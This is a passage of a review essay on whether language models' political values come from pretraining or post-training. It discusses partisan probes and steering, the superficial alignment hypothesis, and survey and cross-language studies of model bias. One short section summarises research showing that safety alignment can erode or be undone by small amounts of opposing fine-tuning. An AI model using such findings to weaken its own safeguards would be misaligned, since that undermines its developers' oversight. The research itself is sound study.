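The method comes from an earlier paper, *The Amplifying Mirror* (Tam, 2026), which ran 190,491 tweets by members of the US Congress through the instruct version. At each of the model's 32 layers, the internal state is a list of 4,096 numbers. Tam trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the author's party from those numbers. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of internal states, and a state's position along it is its partisan score, positive for Republican and negative for Democratic. At layer 18, given one Republican and one Democratic tweet, the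 probe gave the Republican tweet the higher score about 94% of the time. When Tam asked the model which party a tweet came from, it was right only 64.4% of the time, partly because many of the tweets had nothing partisan in them.

Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, mostly on politics, history or science. The base model's scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25. It usually continued a sentence in the voice its opening suggested, writing about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own terms, and about the American Civil Liberties Union as "we". The instruct version's scores ranged from −0.01 to 0.39, and it gave a balanced overview for every political prompt.

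Tam then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that describes a model's internal state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary (here 64 at a time out of 32,768). Five of the features seemed to represent political content, such as attacks on Joe Biden or progressive advocacy. They were occasionally active in the base model but inactive in the instruct version on all 84 prompts. Adding the anti-Biden feature while the base model was writing made it call federal diversity programmes "a joke". The instruct version still described the programmes neutrally when the same feature was added.

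Tam concludes from this that post-training disconnected the partisan structure from the model's output without removing it, so the neutrality is superficial and could fail. This fits earlier findings on toxicity and safety, where fine-tuning appeared to bypass unwanted capabilities and leave them in place. But the argument that the same happens with political values has several gaps.

The probe came only from the instruct version. As Tam acknowledges, the probe's scores can't show whether a state in the base model is Republican or Democratic, so the narrower range doesn't measure how much partisanship post-training suppressed. Some of the narrowing may also come from the prompt format. The instruct version's answers often start a new sentence instead of finishing the one given, which suggests it received the prompts as chat messages. If so, every prompt ended with the same formatting tokens,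 and that alone would make the internal states more alike. The feature labels are doubtful too, because a feature that Tam associates with social justice also responded to prompts about healthy breakfasts, retirement savings and buying a car.

The word "disconnected" also seems too strong, given the earlier paper's results. In that paper, Tam pushed the instruct version along the whole partisan direction, by 15% to 30% of the size of its internal state, and the text became partisan. A push one way produced text calling Medicare for All "a nightmare for taxpayers", while the opposite push produced text calling it more equitable. Small pushes along single features evidently affect the instruct version less than large pushes along the whole direction. But the effects weren't reliable. A push to the right on repealing Obamacare still produced an argument against repeal that cited medical associations.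 Removing the direction entirely left some answers leaning right and others left.

Even a perfect probe would not show whether such a direction amounts to a value. The probe detects which party wrote a text, and any model that predicts political text well needs a similar ability, because Republicans and Democrats continue the same sentence differently. A model can recognize a political view without holding it, just as a historian can identify a royalist pamphlet without being a royalist. If a model's values are the fairly stable positions it expresses, then Llama's base model is a poor example of a model with hidden partisan values. It continued one sentence by calling Medicare for All a disaster and another by calling abortion "a right, not a privilege". Post-training taught a model that could write for either side to stay neutral. Evidence of a hidden value would have to show that the base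 model usually leans one way, and that the chat model returns to that leaning when something disrupts its training in neutrality.

The log-odds equation can illustrate what a real mask would look like. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a base model gives left-leaning answers to a question 60% of the time, right-leaning ones 30% and balanced ones 10%. Post-training then adds a reward that raises the log-odds of balanced answers by 6 and treats the other two alike. Balanced answers rise to about 98%, left-leaning ones fall to 1.5% and right-leaning ones to 0.7%. The model looks neutral in ordinary use, but the odds between left and right are still 2 to 1, and a test that forbids balanced answers would reveal them. Tam makes a related point about real tests. A model that would normally give both sides has to pick one on a forced-choice questionnaire, and its choices may lean left even though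 its ordinary answers don't.

If post-training only added a balanced style and left the model's preferences unchanged, forced-choice results should be the same before and after it. In the comparisons by Aldahoul and colleagues and by Bladon and Bent, the results usually changed, so post-training can change the preferences as well as the style.

### Superficial alignment and the drift back

The idea that post-training is shallow predates the research on partisan directions. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that post-training mainly teaches it which style and format to use with users. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter Llama model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, with no preference optimisation. In a blind comparison on 300 prompts, human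 judges rated its answers at least as good as those of GPT-4, then the leading model, 43% of the time.

This was a claim about knowledge and format, not values, and the experiment's most relevant result on values is ambiguous. Only 13 of the fine-tuning examples showed the model declining all or part of a harmful request, yet the fine-tuned model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. Perhaps the base model already distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones and the examples only showed it what to do about them, but even then the decision to refuse came from the examples.

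Critics of the hypothesis have objected that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more fine-tuning than this. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) blame part of the dispute on vague terms and offer a measurable version of the hypothesis. They ask how long a program must be to reach a given score on a task if it can use the pretrained model and the model's size isn't counted. They tested mathematics, translation and following instructions. For some tasks, a program of about 151 kilobytes, roughly the size of a small photograph, was enough for strong performance.

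Even if this version of the hypothesis is right about knowledge, it could explain almost nothing about where a model's politics come from, because political values take so little information to specify. A list of which side to take on 200 yes-or-no issues needs only 200 bits. Post-training could determine every one of those choices, even if the base model supplied nearly everything the chatbot needs to argue for them, including the facts, the arguments and the language.

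A stronger claim is that models resist post-training and tend to drift back. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, call this elasticity and compare it to springs in a row, where the stiffest spring stretches least. In their theory, when further training disturbs a model, the change in how well it fits each earlier dataset is inversely proportional to that dataset's size:

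size of pretraining data × change in its fit ≈ size of post-training data × change in its fit

If the pretraining text is 2,000 times as large as the post-training data, the disturbance should affect the model's fit to the post-training data about 2,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining text. However, the derivation treats the model as though it had learned all the datasets together. Real training is sequential, and the theory doesn't include the advantage this gives to the data learned last.

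In one of their two kinds of experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned Llama models in three steps and saved a copy after each. They then trained earlier copies on the answers of later ones, and vice versa. Training error was always lower when a later copy was trained on an earlier one's answers, though in the closest case the figures were 0.1719 and 0.1721. This may be weak evidence about pretraining, since it could be easier for a model to return to a recent state than to reach a new one.

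The other experiment is more persuasive. The researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive film reviews, or on as many safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite kind. Models that had seen more positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The decline slowed after the initial drop, which would be expected if the models were settling back near their pretrained behaviour. The initial drop was also faster in larger models and in copies of TinyLlama pretrained on 3 trillion tokens instead of 2 trillion. However, the second round of training actively pushed the models in the negative direction, so the experiment doesn't show them drifting back on their own. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on this account and links the drift to the training examples that differ most from what the aligned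 model would have answered.

If elasticity applies to politics, further fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as cookery or computer code, should move a chat model's politics back towards those of its base model. Qwen should become more neutral on China, and most chat models should move towards the centre on American policy. None of these experiments tested that, since they used film reviews, factual questions and safety. The nearest political evidence is less favourable to the theory. In the experiment by Graf and colleagues, SFT removed most of the preference created by text planted in the pretraining data, especially in larger models. A preference acquired in pretraining is therefore not necessarily permanent, though one with far more text behind it might last longer.

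## Whether base models hold political values that can be measured

The argument that post-training determines a model's political values relies heavily on the finding that base models score close to neutral on political tests. But a neutral score can mean three things. The model may have no preference. It may have conflicting preferences that average out, for example if it takes whichever side the preceding text suggests. Or it may have a preference that the test fails to detect, because something other than the question determines its answers.

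If base models have no preference, post-training must have created the chat model's values. If the tests miss a preference, those values may come from pretraining, and post-training may only have made them visible. Conflicting preferences would split the credit, since pretraining would have supplied both positions and post-training would have selected one. The average score can't separate these cases, but other evidence can:

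| Behind the neutral score | Answers to single questions | Score on a test the model handles better |
|---|---|---|
| No preference | About even | Stays near zero |
| Conflicting preferences | Firm, but on different sides depending on the question or the preceding text | Stays near zero |
| A preference the test misses | Depend on the order or labels of the options | Moves away from zero |

### How random answers imitate neutrality

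Suppose a scale runs from −1 (every answer right-wing) to 1 (every answer left-wing), and a model leans left by 0.8, which means 90% left-wing answers and 10% right-wing ones. Now suppose the format confuses the model so much that it answers at random three times in four. Random answers average zero, so:

score = 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0 = 0.2

With a score of 0.2, the model looks almost neutral. If post-training only taught it to handle the format, its score would rise to 0.8, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that post-training had made it left-wing. Asking thousands of questions could establish that the original score is 0.2 rather than zero, but not whether the model has a weak lean or a strong one hidden by its trouble with the format.

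Random answers could explain two findings that seem to conflict, because they weaken a model's measured lean without reversing it. Aldahoul and colleagues found most base models near the centre on American surveys, while Ceron and colleagues found that Olmo 3's base model leaned weakly in the same direction as its chat versions.

Random answering probably doesn't fully explain the gap between base and chat models on the American surveys. The base models that Aldahoul and colleagues kept gave the same answer in both orders more than 85% of the time. A model that answers a question at random would change its answer about half the time when the order changes, so these models can have answered at most 30% of the questions at random. That much randomness would shrink a typical chat model's score of −2.75 to roughly −1.9. Llama's base model scored −1.73, so noise could explain most of its distance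 from the chat version, but it can't explain Qwen's difference of 3.4 points.

A fixed answering habit is harder to rule out than random answering. A model that answered "support" to every policy would pass the order check perfectly, and it would score near the centre on a survey that mixes liberal and conservative policies. A habit can also look like a political leaning. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) classifies 36 of the Political Compass test's 62 statements as right-wing and 20 as left-wing, so a model that disagreed with every statement would score left of centre if each statement counted equally.

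### What base models do with a survey

*Polyglots or Multitudes?* (Labat, Ollion and Yvon, 2026) measured how consistently more than thirty open models answered ten questions from the European Values Study, using human translations in eight languages. Each question had five options, usually ranging from strong agreement to strong disagreement. The study tried all 120 orders of the options, two kinds of label and three ways of ending the prompt, which made 5,760 versions of each question across the eight languages. It then calculated how often each model gave its most common answer. Random choice would score 20%.

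Only seven models scored above 40%, all of them chat models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 62.7% as a chat model and 27.6% as a base model. The order of the options accounted for 0.93 of the 2.28 bits of variation in the base model's answers, and the language of the question for only 0.015. In the chat model's answers, order and language accounted for similar amounts (0.20 and 0.24 bits).

The contrast is weaker for other models. Google's Gemma 2 27B scored only 25.1% even as a chat model. When Labat and colleagues grouped the options into agree, neutral and disagree, so that random choice would score about 40%, the base version of Qwen 2.5 7B scored 65.6% and the chat version 64.2%. This model shifted most in the tests by Aldahoul and colleagues and by Bladon and Bent. If its base version answers about as consistently as its chat version, noise is a poor explanation for those shifts. Llama's base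 model was much noisier, yet it was the one that leaned clearly left on the American survey. If noise made base models look neutral, one would expect the noisier model to look more neutral, though this comparison is only suggestive because the formats differed.

A larger study gives more reason to doubt that base models hold measurable values. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) asked 43 models 25 questions from a US Census Bureau survey. Many models favoured whichever option was labelled "A". When the researchers averaged over different orders of the answer options, base models of every size gave nearly equal probability to every option, even when asked whether the person had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no.

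A language model has no sex or health insurance, so spreading its answers evenly on a census form may be reasonable. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in opinion polls, where models looked most similar to whichever groups had the most evenly spread answers. This could also explain why Santurkar and colleagues found that base models resemble moderates and people on low incomes. In those polls, moderates gave more evenly spread answers than other ideological groups, so a model that answered at random would look like a moderate.

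Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, designed a test for both base and fine-tuned models. When asked a political question directly, the base models they tested rarely had "yes" or "no" among their ten most likely next tokens. They therefore began each prompt with 60 questions from a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire and one politician's real answers, then added one more question. They repeated this with the answers of 192 members of parliament, and measured bias as the model's average probability of "yes" minus the share of members who said yes.

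They also reworded each of the seven final questions in 50 ways. Bias scores varied less across these wordings in base models than in chat models. For Llama 3.1 70B, the standard deviation was 4.3 percentage points in the base version and 14.5 in the chat version.

However, a model's answers can be stable because they don't depend on the question. The base version of OLMo, a predecessor of Olmo 3, answered "no" every time. Llama 70B's base version gave "yes" an average probability of 55%, with little variation between questions. The members were fairly evenly divided on five of the seven questions, so a model that always gave "yes" a probability near 50% would score as almost unbiased.

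Haller and colleagues conclude that post-training has a small or moderate effect on most questions but sometimes reverses the bias. Their clearest reversal was on whether it is best for a child if one parent stays home full-time. About 30% of the members agreed. The bias scores imply that the base model gave "yes" about 51% and the chat model about 3%. The model seems to have gone from having hardly any position to having a firm one, rather than reversing an opinion.

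### Predicting party texts instead of asking questions

Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, avoid questionnaires. They cite Labat and colleagues as showing that surveys can't assess base models because the answers vary too much with the phrasing. This overstates the study, which varied the options and the format but not the wording, and found some base models nearly as consistent as their chat versions. Still, a test that requires no answers avoids the problem of inconsistent ones.

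Lerner and Yvon measured how well models predict texts from different parties. The probabilities that a model gives to the tokens of a text combine into a measure called perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P(text) ÷ number of tokens)

A perplexity of 16 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. The researchers call a model politically fair if its perplexity is the same for every party.

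They tested five base models and their chat versions: Gemma 3 4B, Qwen3 4B and 8B, and Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The texts, in 37 languages, were party manifestos, debates in national parliaments and speeches in the European Parliament. They matched the manifestos and national debates by length because longer texts are easier to predict.

These are the results for Llama 3.1 70B on speeches in the European Parliament, where a lower number means more predictable text:

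| Group | Base model | Chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Social democrats (S&D) | 17.7 | 20.4 |
| Centre-right (EPP) | 17.8 | 20.4 |
| Eurosceptic right (EFD) | 17.9 | 20.5 |
| Radical left (NGL) | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Liberals (ALDE) | 20.6 | 23.8 |
| Greens and regionalists (EFA) | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| Conservatives (ECR) | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Members outside any group | 21.7 | 25.2 |

Post-training made all the texts harder to predict but hardly changed their ranking by predictability. For the Qwen and Llama models, the correlation between base and chat perplexity across the groups reached 0.99. Among the manifestos, compared across ten languages, those of social democratic parties were usually the most predictable and those of nationalist and radical right parties the least, both before and after post-training. Lerner and Yvon conclude that political fairness, as they define it, comes from pretraining and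 that post-training hardly affects it.

The conclusion is sound for predictability, which also matters in practice, since chat models tended to translate a group's speeches less well when they were harder for the base model to predict. But predicting a text isn't the same as agreeing with it. A party's speeches may be easy to predict because the party is large and its phrases appear widely on the web, or because its members talk about routine subjects. The European Parliament results also don't follow a left-right order. The social democrats, the centre-right and a Eurosceptic group score almost equally, while the greens and the liberals score worse.

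The correlation of 0.99 is also weaker evidence about values than it seems, because rare words and unusual subjects make a text hard to predict for both versions of a model, whatever their politics. Post-training could reverse a model's answer on immigration while barely changing how well it predicts speeches about immigration. A more direct test of stance would compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the position they take, which would cancel out the effects of subject and most of the effects of style.

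### Doubts about questionnaires for chat models

Questionnaires can mislead even when a model follows the format. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) reviewed 12 studies that used the Political Compass test on language models, 10 of which forced the models to pick an option. When they tested ten chat models without forcing a choice, five gave either no valid answers or only one, and even the most compliant model did not choose an option for about a quarter of the statements. In a sample of these failures, 63% gave arguments for both sides. This supports Tam's point that a forced choice may not reflect a model's ordinary answers.

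Small changes in wording also shifted the scores. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion, instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, moved it from −1.5 to −3.2 on the economic axis and from −1.9 to −4.4 on the social one. That shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's own website. When the models answered in free text, GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 of the 62 statements, and a Mistral model did so on 23. Neither model switched the other way on any statement, so writing freely may simply have encouraged disagreement.

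Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, found similar problems with tests of cultural values. Reversing the order of the answer scale, or asking for a number instead of words, often moved the average answer by more than the typical difference between countries. In another test, GPT-4o compared the value of human lives in 11 countries. It ranked some countries above others when it had to choose, but chose "no preference" for every pair when the researchers added a neutral option.

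Defenders of these tests can reply that the direction of a leaning is often more stable than its size. Röttger and colleagues tested two models with ten wordings, and each model stayed in the same quarter of the political compass. Political leanings also appear outside questionnaires. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) cites IssueBench, a test based on realistic requests for writing help, which revealed persistent biases on particular issues across models.

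Averaging over many wordings, as Ceron and colleagues did, also removes some of the instability. But it can't restore a political lean that random answers have diluted, and it can hide conflicting preferences. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a base model is better understood as a mixture of many possible characters than as one person with fixed opinions. They suggest that post-training gives a chat model default positions, which are more meaningful to measure. The base version of Llama in Tam's experiment fits this description, since it produced arguments for either side depending on how a sentence began. For such a model, the average depends on which openings the researcher chooses.

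### What a fair test would need

A fair comparison needs a format that both kinds of model can handle, and it should report how much probability each model puts on valid answers. Bladon and Bent reported this, which showed that Mistral's base model was unusable. Worked examples help base models give valid answers, but they can also affect which answer a model chooses. Haller and colleagues found that replacing the politicians' real answers with random ones changed some bias scores substantially, and that the last example had an especially strong effect. The examples should therefore vary in content and order, and both versions of a model should get the same ones.

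Researchers should present the options in every order and pair each statement with its opposite, so that a habit of saying "yes" or choosing "A" cancels out. They should also run the test with and without a neutral option, and publish the answers to individual questions as well as the average. Repeating each question after different opening texts would help show whether a score near zero comes from indifference or from conflicting positions.

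Researchers should also check that the test can detect a leaning when there is one. In *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), larger models moved apart on the political compass when given different political personas, while the smallest stayed near the centre. If a model stays near the centre even when prompted to take a side, its neutral score without that prompt is very weak evidence of neutrality. For a base model, the equivalent would be to begin the prompt with a passage by a committed partisan.

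Easy factual questions in the same format could give a rough estimate of the noise. A model that knows the answers but responds at random three times in four would get 62.5% of yes-or-no questions right (25% from knowledge and half of the other 75% by luck). A researcher could then divide the political score of 0.2 by 0.25 to recover the lean of 0.8. This correction assumes that the model is equally noisy on facts and politics, which may not be true. A safer approach would be to improve the format until the model gets nearly all the factual questions right, then check whether its political score has changed.

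## Whether prompt language or the developer's country explains more

Base models are difficult to question, so most research on national differences compares finished chat models and varies the prompt language, the developer's country or both. Neither factor corresponds to a single stage of training, but the comparison can rule out some explanations. For example, if the differences came only from the web text available in each language, models from different countries should give similar answers to the same prompt in the same language.

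### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

The broadest comparison is *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*. Its latest version, from January 2026, covers 19 chat models: six American, four Chinese, three Russian, two French, and one each from Germany, Israel, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In late 2024, Buyl and colleagues asked each model to describe 3,991 people with some political relevance, in every official UN language it supports (Arabic, Chinese, English, French, Russian or Spanish). Then, in a new conversation, they showed the model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

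This avoids most of the problems with questionnaires, because "Tell me about Edward Snowden" is something users really ask, and it doesn't ask for the model's opinion. But the same model writes and grades the descriptions, so a low score for a Hong Kong activist could come from a hostile description or from harsh grading of a neutral one.

The researchers had GPT-4 tag each person with causes such as equality, nationalisation or Marxism, and averaged the ratings for each tag. They also subtracted each language's overall average, so that higher ratings for everyone in one language wouldn't be mistaken for a political difference.

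The prompt language clearly affected the answers. Answers in Chinese were relatively favourable to China, and answers in Russian were relatively critical of the West. Answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar, and favoured people associated with human rights, peace, equality and minority groups. Other researchers have also found nearly uniform opinions across Western languages.

Models differed by developer's region in ways similar to how they differed by prompt language. Western models favoured much the same causes as models prompted in Western languages. Russian models gave relatively favourable ratings to people associated with anti-imperialism, nationalisation and Marxism and, somewhat contradictorily, to both supporters and critics of the United States. The two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, differed most from the rest and gave relatively low ratings to people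 associated with human rights, equality and peace.

However, these regional averages partly reflect the language of the prompts. The Russian models answered only in Russian and English, and the Arab models only in Arabic and English, so about half of each region's answers were to prompts in the local language. Claude, Gemini, GPT-4o and Grok answered in all six languages. Some of the distance between Russian and Western models would therefore appear even if all the models answered identically in each language.

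The study's most striking contrast deliberately varies both the prompt language and the developer's country. American models prompted in English gave much higher ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, while Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave higher ratings mostly to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. This shows how much two users' answers can differ, but not how much of the difference comes from the language.

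Comparisons within one country and one language are cleaner. Among the four Chinese models, all answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was the most favourable to people associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Wenxiaoyan, from the search company Baidu, gave relatively high ratings to people associated with central planning. The two also fell on opposite sides of the group on the United States and Europe versus China and Russia. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market while Alibaba wants Qwen to compete abroad. This is plausible but rests on one company of each kind. Among American models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to progressive causes, and xAI's Grok preferred people associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. The OpenAI and Anthropic models were closer to Grok than to Gemini.

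The study therefore supports a modest version of the claim in its title. Models differ by developer, often in ways one would expect from the developer's country. But the researchers didn't measure any developer's ideology, and they say they didn't try to identify causes. Since a company controls both pretraining and fine-tuning, either stage could make its model reflect the company's ideology.

Silma is more informative than the averages because its Saudi developer fine-tuned it from Google's Gemma. It still landed at the conservative and nationalist end of the researchers' map, beside Jais, which its developer pretrained on Arabic and English text. Google's Gemini was near the other end. This looks like evidence that post-training influences a model's political values, but part of the gap again comes from the language mix, since half of Silma's answers were in Arabic and Gemini's were in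 all six languages.

### Sixty issues in English and Chinese

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the two factors better by giving two American and two Chinese models the same prompts in both languages. They drew 60 issues from 13,374 news articles. American outlets supplied the 30 issues about China, and Chinese outlets supplied the 30 about the United States. The prompts were ordinary requests for help with writing, such as a letter to one's boss or the plot of a novel about the issue. With 100 templates, three framings and two languages, that makes 36,000 prompts. (The published statistics imply about 12,000 answers per model, which would fit an analysis of only one framing.)

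Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers into five classes, from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable, plus refusals. Its labels scored 0.81 against human labels in English and 0.80 in Chinese, where 1 is a perfect match. Its errors are therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between languages.

The table subtracts the percentage of unfavourable answers from the percentage of favourable ones, using the study's published distributions:

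| Model | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −22.2 | +13.4 | +11.6 | +19.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | −27.8 | −10.6 | +3.1 | +8.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −18.0 | +23.2 | −5.5 | −13.6 |
| Qwen 3 | −14.3 | +28.2 | −5.8 | −16.1 |

On the China issues, every model was more favourable in Chinese than in English, by between 17 and 43 points. In English, the Chinese models were only about 9 points more favourable than the American ones. On the US issues, the developer's country mattered more. Switching to Chinese made the American models somewhat more favourable and the Chinese models more critical. Lim and Röttger write that models in general are more critical of the United States in Chinese, but their averages show this only for the two Chinese models.

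These averages are a rough guide, because a favourable text about an issue isn't always favourable to the country. The US list includes the role of giant pandas in diplomacy and China's publication of a report on American human rights, and a text that praises that report isn't praising the United States.

Still, the American models' pattern resembles the one in Waight and colleagues' audits, in which Chinese prompts made answers about China more favourable but had no clear effect on answers about the United States. This is slightly puzzling if pretraining is the explanation, because Chinese state media often criticises the United States. A model that had fully absorbed the state media's outlook should describe the United States more negatively, as well as China more favourably, when prompted in Chinese.

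The gap between American and Chinese models was also much wider in Chinese than in English, growing from about 9 to 24 points on the China issues and from 13 to 28 on the US issues. The effect of the developer's country therefore depends on the prompt language, and which of the two explains more has no single answer even for these four models. Chinese developers do something that mainly affects answers in Chinese, which could be post-training in Chinese or a different selection of Chinese text.

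### Where each factor matters most

To compare the factors issue by issue, Lim and Röttger used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two distributions of answers are:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q) ÷ 2) − (H(P) + H(Q)) ÷ 2

P and Q are the shares of answers in each class for the two groups, and H is entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the classes. The result is zero if the two groups answer identically and grows as their answers diverge. The researchers measured the effect of country by comparing American and Chinese models in the same language, and the effect of language by comparing English and Chinese prompts within models from the same country.

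Averaged over all issues, language had the larger effect, at 0.066 against 0.056. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.038) but amounts to only about an eighth of a standard deviation. The individual issues are far more varied:

| Issue | Effect of country | Effect of language |
|---|---|---|
| China's response to COVID-19 | 0.021 | 0.229 |
| Chinese foreign influence campaigns | 0.104 | 0.348 |
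| US influence in Latin America | 0.096 | 0.021 |
| The US approach to pandemics | 0.099 | 0.030 |
| China's control over Tibet | 0.414 | 0.167 |
| The treatment of Uyghurs in China | 0.467 | 0.172 |

The first four rows illustrate the study's general result that prompt language mattered more on China issues and the developer's country mattered more on US issues. Language had a significantly stronger effect on nine China issues and two US issues, while country had a stronger effect on six US issues and two China issues. On the other 41 issues, neither effect was clearly stronger.

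The last two rows contradict the paper's abstract, which names sovereignty and human rights as the areas where language matters most. Tibet and the Uyghurs are the clearest examples of those areas on the list, but the developer's country had its two largest effects in the study on these topics. Language mattered more than the developer's country on other subjects, including Xi Jinping's approach to governance and China's push for technological self-reliance.

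Refusals can't explain the gap between the two countries' models on Tibet and the Uyghurs, since they made up no more than 3% of answers in either language or from either country's models. The gap appears in both languages but is larger in Chinese. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was 0.65 between the developer's country and the models' answers on Tibet with English prompts and 0.91 with Chinese ones. For the Uyghurs, it was 0.60 and 0.94. Because companies in both countries have access to the same web text, deliberate choices by Chinese developers, in filtering or in post-training, are the better explanation.

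Answers about COVID-19 showed the opposite pattern, changing greatly with the prompt language but hardly at all with the developer's country. The most likely cause is a source that all four companies share, such as Chinese web text. Lim and Röttger also call differences in training data a plausible cause, although they present their results as purely descriptive. If this is right, the prompt language affects answers about China largely because of pretraining, while Chinese developers give a few especially sensitive subjects extra treatment.

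### Left and right in other languages

On the ordinary left–right scale, the developer's country seems to matter much less. In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025), Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues gave the Political Compass test to seven open chat models in 14 languages, with 11 wordings of the request in each. The models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 3, two Llama 3.1 models and two Aya Expanse models from the Canadian company Cohere. Nearly every model, including the Chinese ones, gave its most consistently left-libertarian answers in English. This fits the earlier finding by Aldahoul and colleagues that chat models from three countries ended up close to strong Democrats.

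Larger models were further towards the libertarian left, but not in every language. The smaller Aya model's answers in Turkish were in the authoritarian-right quadrant, and the larger Aya model's were closer to the centre but did not reach it. The larger Llama model's answers in Turkish and Slovenian were among its most centrist.

Larger models also usually showed statistically significant differences between more pairs of languages. For Aya, the number of pairs that differed on the social axis rose from 28 to 53 out of 91. Gurgurov and colleagues think that larger models develop more distinct political views in each language. A simpler possibility is that larger models answer more consistently, which makes a difference of the same size easier to detect.

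The researchers mention both pretraining data and post-training as possible reasons for the English result. English usually dominates both, and their experiment can't show which is responsible. An early study, *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus et al., 2023), found that translating survey questions into a language didn't necessarily make a model's answers most similar to those of that language's speakers. This gives reason to doubt that a prompt brings out the opinions of the people who speak its language, which the Turkish and Slovenian results might suggest.

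A comparison of German and English found a smaller effect of language. Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025), in *Large Means Left*, used the 38 statements of the Wahl-O-Mat, a German voting-advice test. They measured how far each model agreed with five parties in the German parliament, turned the agreement into an imaginary share of seats, and calculated an average position:

position = Σ(party's place × its seats) ÷ total seats

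Party positions range from −1 for the party seated furthest left to 1 for the one seated furthest right. The models averaged 15.0% left of centre in English and 13.5% in German. Size made a bigger difference than language. Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters averaged 9% left of centre, those with 32 billion averaged 14%, and larger ones averaged 22%. If a study compares a large American model with a small one from elsewhere, an effect of size could easily look like a national difference.

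Exler and colleagues conclude that a model's origin doesn't influence its political leaning, but they base this on one pair of models. DeepSeek-R1 was 1.8 points closer to the centre than S1, a reasoning model that American researchers fine-tuned from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Since S1 was built on a Chinese model, this is barely a comparison between countries. The conclusion may well be correct, but the evidence from Qwen, Llama and Aya supports it better.

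### A Russian model on Soviet history

*Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, by Salnikov and colleagues, tested four models, including GigaChat-Max from the Russian bank Sberbank. The Russian model allows a test of whether models favor their developer's country outside the rivalry between American and Chinese companies. The researchers wrote a neutral description and two opposing national accounts of each of 109 historical events, such as the Korean War. The models were not told which country each account represented, and had to choose the correct account or say that both were right or both were wrong.

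With English prompts, GigaChat chose the American account over the Soviet one by 64% to 28%, and the Chinese account over the Soviet one by 45% to 21%. It also preferred the American account to the Chinese one by 71% to 14%. If models generally took their own country's side, one would expect GigaChat to prefer the Soviet account, although a Russian company in the 2020s might not want to defend the Soviet Union. The wording of the accounts may also have influenced the result, since a model might prefer a more direct statement whatever its politics. In the paper's example from the Greek Civil War, the American account says that the United States helped to defend Greek democracy, while the Soviet account mostly reports how the Soviet Union viewed the situation.

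GigaChat strongly preferred American accounts only when it wasn't told which country each account represented. When the researchers labelled the accounts by country, GigaChat chose the American one over the Chinese one 14% of the time and called the two equally correct 64% of the time.

Salnikov and colleagues call the effect of prompt language marginal, which understates some of their results. When the prompts were in Chinese, GPT-4o-mini and GigaChat each chose the American account over the Chinese one about 21 percentage points less often, while Qwen chose it 21 points more often. This pair of countries had only 14 events, so 21 points is a difference of three events. The results therefore show neither a consistent language effect nor the stability that the researchers describe.

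GigaChat's preference for American accounts is also in some tension with the results of Buyl and colleagues, whose three Russian models, including a version of GigaChat, were relatively favourable to anti-imperialists and Marxists. However, the two studies gave models different tasks. The three models are also a weak basis for generalising about Russian AI because their histories differ so much. One of them, Vikhr, is a Russian fine-tune of a model from the French company Mistral.

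### What can look like a language effect

Answers can differ between languages even if the model's political position doesn't. The translation may be stronger or weaker than the original, the model may refuse or hedge more often in one language, or the language may imply a different country. The studies deal with these problems to very different degrees:

| Study | Translation | Refusals and neutral answers | Country in question |
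|---|---|---|---|
| Buyl and colleagues | One short prompt per language | Removes refusals and mistaken descriptions | Clear from the person named |
| Lim and Röttger | By hand, with checks | Counts refusals as a separate class | Named in most issues |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Official test translations, with a machine-translated request | Reports unanswered statements by language | Often left open |
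| Exler and colleagues | By native German speakers | Counts neutral as a middle position | Germany |
| Salnikov and colleagues | Google Translate, with checks | Offers "both correct" and "both wrong" | Clear from the event |

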